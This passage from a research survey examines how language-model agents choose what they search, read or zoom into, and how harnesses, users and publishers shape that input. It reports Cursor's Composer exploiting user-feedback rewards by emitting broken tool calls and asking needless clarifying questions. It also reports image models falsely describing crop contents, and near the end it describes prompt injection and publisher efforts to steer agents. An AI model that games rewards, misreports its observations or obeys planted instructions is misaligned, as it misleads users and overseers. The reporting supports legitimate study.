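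Che and colleagues did not test the prediction losses used in the previous two studies. Zhang, Makhija and colleagues' comparison is also harder to explain away, because both copies of the model went through the same reinforcement learning. But a better score after training on the results of actions does not by itself show that a model has learned what its actions do.

Predicting everything may also be wasteful, since most of what a terminal prints doesn't matter. *Model What Matters* (2026) trains a model to predict only the observations that its later decisions drew on. *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction* (2026) builds prediction targets from the model's statements about what it understands and what it is still uncertain about. Training on these targets consistently beat predicting the next observation in full. This method also comes closest to letting gaps in a model's understanding determine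 what it learns, though the researchers collect the statements only once, before training.

### Records of agents in pretraining

Developers can also train a model on text that imitates this loop. In *Scaling Agents via Continual Pre-training*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) added a training phase between pretraining and post-training. They trained a 30-billion-weight model on about 300 billion tokens, much of it made to resemble the work of a research agent. With each of three kinds of post-training, the model scored an average of 5.8 to 6.5 percentage points higher on four tests than the same model without the added phase.

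A model trained on such records still predicts text that others selected, so the training does not put it in a loop. Much of this text did not come from a working loop either. To avoid paying for searches, Su and colleagues had language models invent questions and write a plan and a first tool call for each, but no program ran the calls. For another part of the data, they took real records, added alternative actions at each step, and kept the real result of the action the agent took.

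The comparison with the unmodified model can't separate the effect of agent records from the effect of training on 300 billion more tokens of any kind. A smaller experiment kept the amount of text fixed at 50 billion tokens and replaced some of the invented plans with the expanded real records. This made no difference on one browsing test, raised the score by 3.1 points on another and lowered it by 2.9 on a third, so text with real results of actions was not clearly better than text without them.

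Su and colleagues kept only the invented plans that a judge thought likely to find the facts needed for the answer, and the judge could see those facts. The surviving queries may then reflect knowledge that a reader of the question wouldn't have. Ortega and colleagues argue that when demonstrations reflect knowledge an imitator lacks, the imitator can mistake its own guesses for evidence.

Records of real work seem to teach models when to look for evidence. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) describes a 32-billion-parameter model that was trained on DeepSeek's records and scored 20.6 percent on terminal tasks. When the researchers left out half of the turns in which DeepSeek had gathered evidence relevant to the task, the score fell to 17.6 percent. Leaving out the same number of turns in which it had explored in a less targeted way lowered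 the score only to 19.7 percent. Lampinen and colleagues' agents had likewise learned how to experiment by training on an expert's records.

These studies don't establish whether a model learns more from its own choices than from somebody else's. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) addresses a similar question for reasoning without tools. It compares training on answers the current model has just written with training on answers from a slightly earlier version, and attributes most of the method's success to the fresh answers. A yoked experiment for search would train one copy of a model on its own searches and a second copy on the first copy's searches.

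### Learning after release

A search result in a deployed model's context meets the learning condition only in the weaker sense. Some harnesses let the model save notes to a file and load them in a later session, which can preserve a finding for months. The notes still affect the model only as text in its context.

This might not matter if contexts keep growing. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (Dwarkesh Podcast, June 2026) presents the argument that people often need six months in a job before they are worth their salary, and that a model with a large enough context window could hold those six months of work in it. The essay is skeptical of this argument, and its subtitle is a complaint that AI companies are throwing away their most valuable data.

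Cursor, which makes a code editor, retrains its coding agent Composer on how real users respond to it. Daily Dose of Data Science dates Cursor's announcement of this training to March 2026. The company releases a version of the model, collects billions of tokens of interactions, turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the weights and releases the new version. It can repeat this cycle every five hours. Cursor says it uses real people because the person supervising the agent is much harder to simulate than a computer.

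The measured improvements were modest. According to a summary by daily.dev, users kept the agent's edits 2.28 percent more often and sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. The model also learned to exploit the rewards. It produced broken tool calls to avoid negative rewards, and it put off making edits by asking users clarifying questions whose answers it didn't need. Those questions met the control condition because they brought the model new input, and training in the loop had made them more common.

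Cursor has an even shorter cycle for Tab, the model that suggests a programmer's next edit. It takes Cursor 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next training step. Cursor trains Tab on whether people accept or reject its suggestions, using data from more than 400 million requests a day. One resulting version made 21 percent fewer suggestions and had a 28 percent higher acceptance rate. Tab's suggestions determine which reactions it learns from, but this is a very limited form of input selection because Tab doesn't look anything up.

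Composer is the better example. It runs commands, their output affects what it does next, and users' reactions to the outcome change its weights within hours. This meets the stricter form of the learning condition in a system that people are using, and the updates come much faster than the year between model generations that Kulveit and colleagues estimated in 2023. Composer still learns slowly compared with an animal, and because the company pools many people's sessions into one set of weights, a single session may have no lasting effect.

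Continuous learning, in which each interaction immediately changes the weights, is harder. New material tends to overwrite what a network has already learned, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, from January 2026, contrasts this with the brain, where the hippocampus quickly stores new memories in largely separate groups of neurons and the neocortex changes more gradually. New information can enter a language model's context just as quickly, but it reaches the weights only if the developers collect the session and train on it.

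## Observations of deployed systems and who else shapes their inputs

Most of the experiments so far gave a model a short list of things to ask or look up. In ordinary use, a model can choose from millions of web pages or look at any part of a photograph, and other people help decide what comes back.

### Zooming into images

Some models that accept images can crop them while they reason, which is the closest parallel to human eye movements. The harness gives the model the whole picture, often shrunk to save computation. The model writes reasoning and then a tool call with the coordinates of a rectangle. The harness cuts out that rectangle, enlarges it and adds it to the context as a new image. The model can then answer or crop again.

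A crop often gives a model nothing new, whereas an eye movement brings in fine detail that the edge of the retina had not captured. *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?* (Ge, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined questions that three open models got wrong from the whole picture but right after zooming into the correct region. In the harshest setting, the model first received about a seventeenth of the picture's pixels. Enlarging the relevant part of this shrunken picture added no detail but corrected 47 to 73 percent of the errors, while enlarging a random region corrected 1 to 3 percent. The larger copy takes up more tokens, and the model can then make out things it had already received.

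Such a zoom is mostly transformation and only partly acquisition, in the terms Liu and colleagues use for epistemic actions. Ge and colleagues also supplied the correct regions, so their study doesn't test whether models choose the right regions.

In *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) let six open models choose their own crops of a picture and compared their answers with and without the zoom tool. The tool's effect varied widely across five sets of questions about small details. Mini-o3 gained 21.3 percentage points on one set, while Qwen3-VL-8B lost 3.7 on another. The researchers then had the tool return a crop of the same shape from somewhere else in the picture. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on V*, a set of 191 questions.

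| Model | No zoom | Zoom | Zoom returns random crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3 | 83.3 | 83.8 |
| Thyme | 80.2 | 83.2 | 82.2 |
| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2 | 84.8 | 82.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0 | 86.4 | 38.2 |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3 | 87.8 | 23.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2 | 91.1 | 30.4 |

The contents of the crop hardly mattered to the first three models, but the other three depended on them heavily. These three often wrote in their reasoning that the crop did not match the request, and then requested more crops. Mini-o3 reached the limit on tool calls in 85 percent of these runs. Some of the drop in accuracy came from runs that ended without an answer, but accuracy stayed well below normal when the researchers forced the models to answer. The crops therefore affected both these models' answers and where they looked next. The older models in Gurram's experiment, by contrast, seldom caught a mismatch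 between request and result.

Wang and colleagues also measured the effect of single crops in three of the models. They read off the probability the model gave to the right answer minus the probability it gave to the strongest wrong one. Calling this gap $g$, the contribution of a crop's content is

$$\mathrm{VEG}=g_{\text{real crop}}-g_{\text{random crop}},$$

where VEG stands for visual evidence gain. In DeepEyes, the gap grew by 0.41 on average after a real crop and by 0.36 after a random one. Most of the increase in confidence therefore came from having zoomed at all. This resembles the mistake that Ortega and colleagues describe, in which a model treats its own action as evidence, although the extra text in the context might have had the same effect for another reason.

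Qwen3-VL-8B behaved quite differently. A random crop left its gap unchanged, while a real one raised it by 0.20. But 64 percent of its crops came when the gap was already above 0.95, and these raised it by almost nothing. The remaining crops raised it by 0.55 on average. The model uses the crops it requests but often doesn't need them, much like the models that called calculators for easy sums.

Wang and colleagues counted a run as effective if the model was not already confident before its first crop, at least one crop helped, and the model stopped in time. On V*, 8 percent of DeepEyes's runs were effective, compared with 21 percent for Qwen3-VL-8B and 45 percent for Mini-o3.

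Training explains at least part of the problem. In *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced the first crop with one that didn't contain the object, and DeepEyes still reported the object as visible 98.8 percent of the time. CodeV reported the object as missing from 87.9 percent of crops that contained it, even though its developers had rewarded it for zooming into the right region. When Zhao and colleagues repeated DeepEyes's training, its accuracy without zooming rose from 71.9 to 83.3 percent, while its false reports about crops rose from 51.7 to 100 percent. They suspect that the model could answer many of the training questions from the whole picture, so it earned the reward whether or not it used the crop.

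They therefore trained a new model only on questions that its current version answered better when given the correct crop, and also rewarded it for answering without zooming when it could. The resulting model made false claims about 2.2 percent of crops without the object and missed the object in 8.7 percent of crops that contained it. Its accuracy on V* was 90.1 percent, up from 78.5 percent for the starting model. Training can therefore lead a model to ignore the crop or largely prevent it from doing so.

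### What search logs record

DeepResearchGym is a service that lets research agents search fixed copies of the web. In *Agentic Search in the Wild*, Ning, Long and colleagues (2026) analyzed 14.44 million requests that agents sent to it in the second half of 2025, and grouped them into 3.97 million sessions. Nearly half of the sessions had only one query, and 90 percent of the others had ten or fewer. More than half of the follow-up queries arrived within ten seconds. People search less persistently; 78 percent of sessions in the human logs that the paper cites for comparison had only one query.

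A language model labelled how each query differed from the one before. In 37 percent of cases the agent moved to another aspect of the topic, in 32 percent it nearly repeated itself, in 22 percent it narrowed the query, and in 9 percent it broadened it. The near-repeats returned mostly the same pages, so they could add little new information. In fact-finding sessions, near-repeats made up 43 percent of the changes by the ninth step.

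Fifty-four percent of the words that agents added to their queries had appeared in earlier results from the same session. The share was 78 percent when they narrowed a query and 21 percent when they nearly repeated one. This pattern is consistent with agents picking up names and terms from what they read, as the model in the *Curious* transcript seems to have done.

But pages about a topic contain that topic's vocabulary, so an agent that ignored every result and worked through a prepared list of queries would also add many words that appeared in the results. Ning and colleagues say their measure does not show that the results caused the new queries. The logs also omit the agents' prompts and memory, how the harness presented the results, and whether the final answer was right. A session that ends after four queries might have ended because the agent found what it needed or reached a limit,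 or because the program crashed.

Pezzuti, Frieder and colleagues (2026), in *A Picture of Agentic Search*, ran the agents themselves, so they knew more about the setup. They used two models that Jin and colleagues had trained, with three and seven billion weights, and a third agent called AutoRefine. The smallest model seldom searched, making 284 searches for 7,405 questions that required combining facts. On another collection of questions, it once got stuck and made 186 searches in a row. Pezzuti and colleagues cite a study that found people usually give up after rewording a query two or three times. The agents tended to alternate between trying a substantially different query and going back to an old one.

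These patterns of rewording were nearly identical with a basic search engine and a better one. Pezzuti and colleagues conclude that the quality of the results doesn't change how agents search, but their counts suggest that it changes when agents stop. With the better search engine, the seven-billion-weight model made 18,400 searches instead of 21,700 on one collection, and 192,300 instead of 245,000 on another. The model probably found what it needed sooner and stopped, which would be modest evidence of guidance. This is better evidence than the DeepResearchGym logs because Pezzuti and colleagues changed what the searches returned.

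### Changing a result to see what the model does next

Showing that a result guided the next query requires changing the result and keeping everything else the same. In the *Curious* example, that means putting another singer's name in the first passage and checking whether the next query changes to match. A separate edit to something irrelevant, such as one of the perfume's scents, should leave the query the same. Without this second check, a model whose queries changed erratically after any edit would pass the test.

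*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) lists forcing an observation as one of five ways to intervene in an agent's run. It also points out that the records a provider keeps determine which effects anyone can estimate afterward. It argues against removing whole steps, because this puts the system in a situation unlike those it normally encounters.

Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026), in *Bridge Evidence*, used a milder kind of removal. They had a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, answer 1,000 questions by searching Wikipedia. They then deleted one passage it had read and reran the search from that point, repeating this for more than 23,000 passages. One question was which political party the sixth governor of Hawaii belonged to. The first search returned a passage that names Linda Lingle as that governor but doesn't mention her party. The passage doesn't answer the question on its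 own, but it gave the model the name for its next query.

The researchers scored each deletion by its effect on the final answer, how well the next query retrieved relevant passages, and the number of turns. By this combined score, 37 percent of the passages had helped the model. Nearly all of these would have been useless to a reader who saw only the passage and the question.

The median effect on each of the three measures was zero, which makes this weaker evidence of guidance than it sounds. On average, deleting a passage slightly improved both the answer and the next query's results, though it added about 0.13 turns. Harmful passages therefore roughly balanced helpful ones, and some of the 37 percent may reflect erratic reactions to any small change in the context. The experiment shows that results affect what this model does next, but not that they usually improve it. It also measures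 how well the next query worked, not whether that query was for something different.

Another finding supports the Lingle example. Names that helped distinguish relevant passages from irrelevant ones appeared in the model's next query 6.1 percent of the time, compared with 1.5 percent for names that occurred only in irrelevant passages. This is again a correlation, though. A good query would tend to share names with relevant passages even if the model had taken those names from its weights.

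A missing result should also change what an agent does. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) tested three agents, built on DeepSeek, GLM and Qwen models, on 43 tasks. Making one decisive record unavailable in each task made the agents 37 to 45 percentage points less likely to take the action in question, but they still took it in about half of the runs. In 65 of those 66 runs, they had called the tool that should have supplied the record, though some may have called it only after acting. The agents responded more strongly when a record was changed to rule out the action, which made them 55 to 70 points less likely to take it.

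### Searching for what you already believe

Jhaveri and colleagues distinguish two forms of confirmation bias: bias in how a model interprets evidence and bias in what evidence it selects. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, measured both in ten models. They invented 1,000 small fictional worlds, each with 19 to 29 short documents about its people and events, so that models could not rely on their training. One question was who had written the "Tannerholt Meridian Tables". In some runs, the user also named the wrong person as the likely author, said they weren't sure, and asked the model to check.

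The effect of this remark varied by model. GPT-5.6 Luna became 56 percentage points less likely to retrieve any document that supported the right answer, and its accuracy fell by 44 points. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the drops were 41 and 42 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GLM-5 found and opened these documents about as often as before, but their accuracy still fell by 15 and 21 points, so the problem was how they used the evidence. The remark had no detectable effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 5.

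The two GPT models may not have preferred evidence that supported the user's guess. The search tool matched keywords, so a model that searched for the suggested name to check it would mostly get documents containing that name. The effect was also smaller and less consistent when the models had to state their own first guess before searching, so the danger in this experiment came mainly from the user's guess.

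Xiao and Yu also tested whether models abandon an unproductive line of search. They filled the context with either ten earlier searches that had led to a dead end or ten irrelevant searches of the same length. Qwen3-Next switched to a productive approach in 87 percent of runs after the irrelevant searches and in 23.5 percent after the dead end. Seven other models switched 4 to 17 percentage points less often after the dead end, and one was unaffected.

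The prompt described the earlier searches either as the model's own or as a previous assistant's, and the choice made no detectable difference. None should be expected, because the previous assistant knew no more than the model. To test for self-delusion, the researchers would have had to attribute the searches to an expert with inside knowledge.

### Who else decides what a model reads

A single sentence from the user in that experiment changed what the models found. Users and developers also have a more basic influence, since they decide which tools a model gets.

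The harness then limits what each tool returns. In 92 percent of sessions in the DeepResearchGym logs, the number of documents requested per query was one, five or ten, and it changed during only 1.35 percent of sessions. Ning and colleagues infer that many developers hard-coded it. Pezzuti and colleagues gave their agents three documents per search and cut each document off after 512 tokens. A fact further down the page could reach the model only if a different query returned another document containing it. The harness in Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' study allowed four searches and never returned the same passage twice.

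A harness can also prompt a model to look for evidence. Fang and Ke (2025), in *Information Seeking for Robust Decision Making under Partial Observability*, simulated a robot arm whose controller always added the same error to the commanded position. With four existing harnesses, Gemini Flash 2.0 reached the target in 0 to 6 percent of trials. Fang and Ke's harness told the model to test its assumptions before planning, for instance by moving the arm and measuring where it ended up, and the success rate rose to 80 percent. GPT-4o improved less, from at most 12 percent to 22 percent. The model still had to work out which movements would be informative, but the instruction to investigate came from the harness.

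A search engine can influence a model's answer through the order of its results alone. In another of Xiao and Yu's experiments, models had to find out who directed a fictional symposium. The first page of results had one document naming the right person, one naming the wrong person and one irrelevant document. Putting the document with the wrong name above the one with the right name, instead of below it, made models more likely to answer incorrectly. The increase ranged from 8 to 66 percentage points in the nine models with reliable data, and was 26 points for Claude Opus 5 and 46 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

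The order of the documents seems to have affected Opus 5 mainly by changing which ones it read. With the wrong document on top, it opened the right one in only 58 of 200 runs. It never gave the wrong name in those 58 runs, but it did in 43 percent of the other 142. MiniMax M2.5 gave the wrong name in 66 percent of the runs in which it had opened the right document, so reading more would not have been enough to prevent the error.

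When models instead received all the relevant documents at once, the order had no detectable effect on nine of the ten models. This comparison slightly exaggerates the danger of searching. The full set favored the correct name by three documents to two, but the first page of results had one document for each name, and the models could make only three tool calls. The evidence was close to a tie, so the ranking determined the answer. Ranking would probably matter less if the evidence clearly favored one name and the model could read more of it.

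People who publish web pages have an interest in what agents read and recommend. Xiao and Yu mention two other projects from 2026 that study how publishers can influence agents. EcoGEO coordinates search entries and linked pages to steer an agent's browsing and its product recommendations, and FORGE plants evidence to alter the reports that research agents write. A publisher can also hide an instruction in a page, for example to open another page or to ignore a competitor's, which security researchers call prompt injection. It can work because the instruction reaches the model as ordinary tokens in its context, and models don't always distinguish text from a tool from a user's request.

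An agent that follows such an instruction still meets the control condition, since its own tool call brings up the next page. But the choice of page now depends on what the author wants the agent to see rather than on what the agent needs to find out. Logs would not show this difference. If the instruction contained the words of the next query, Ning and colleagues' measure would count those words as taken from earlier evidence, just as it would Linda Lingle's name.

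People who use a search engine are in much the same position. They write the query, but a company's software ranks the pages, and most people rarely look past the first few results. Businesses were rewriting their pages to climb those rankings long before language models could browse. Xiao and Yu based their experiments on biases that psychologists first described in people, including the influence of first impressions and a preference for information that agrees with their existing views. Shared control over what one reads is therefore no reason to deny that a model selects its input, unless it is also a reason to deny that a person using a library catalog does so.

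A person who distrusts a search engine can phone a friend or go and look for themselves, while a model can use only the channels its harness provides. Agents built on the same model may also share its weaknesses, so a page that misleads one could mislead many.

### When looking changes something

Jin and colleagues' model searched a fixed copy of an encyclopedia, which no query could alter, and cropping a photograph leaves the original unchanged. In a live system, though, opening a message can mark it as read, and submitting a form to see the next page also sends the data in the form. A step that a model takes purely to gather evidence can therefore also be a pragmatic action, and the model may be unable to tell this from the tool's description.
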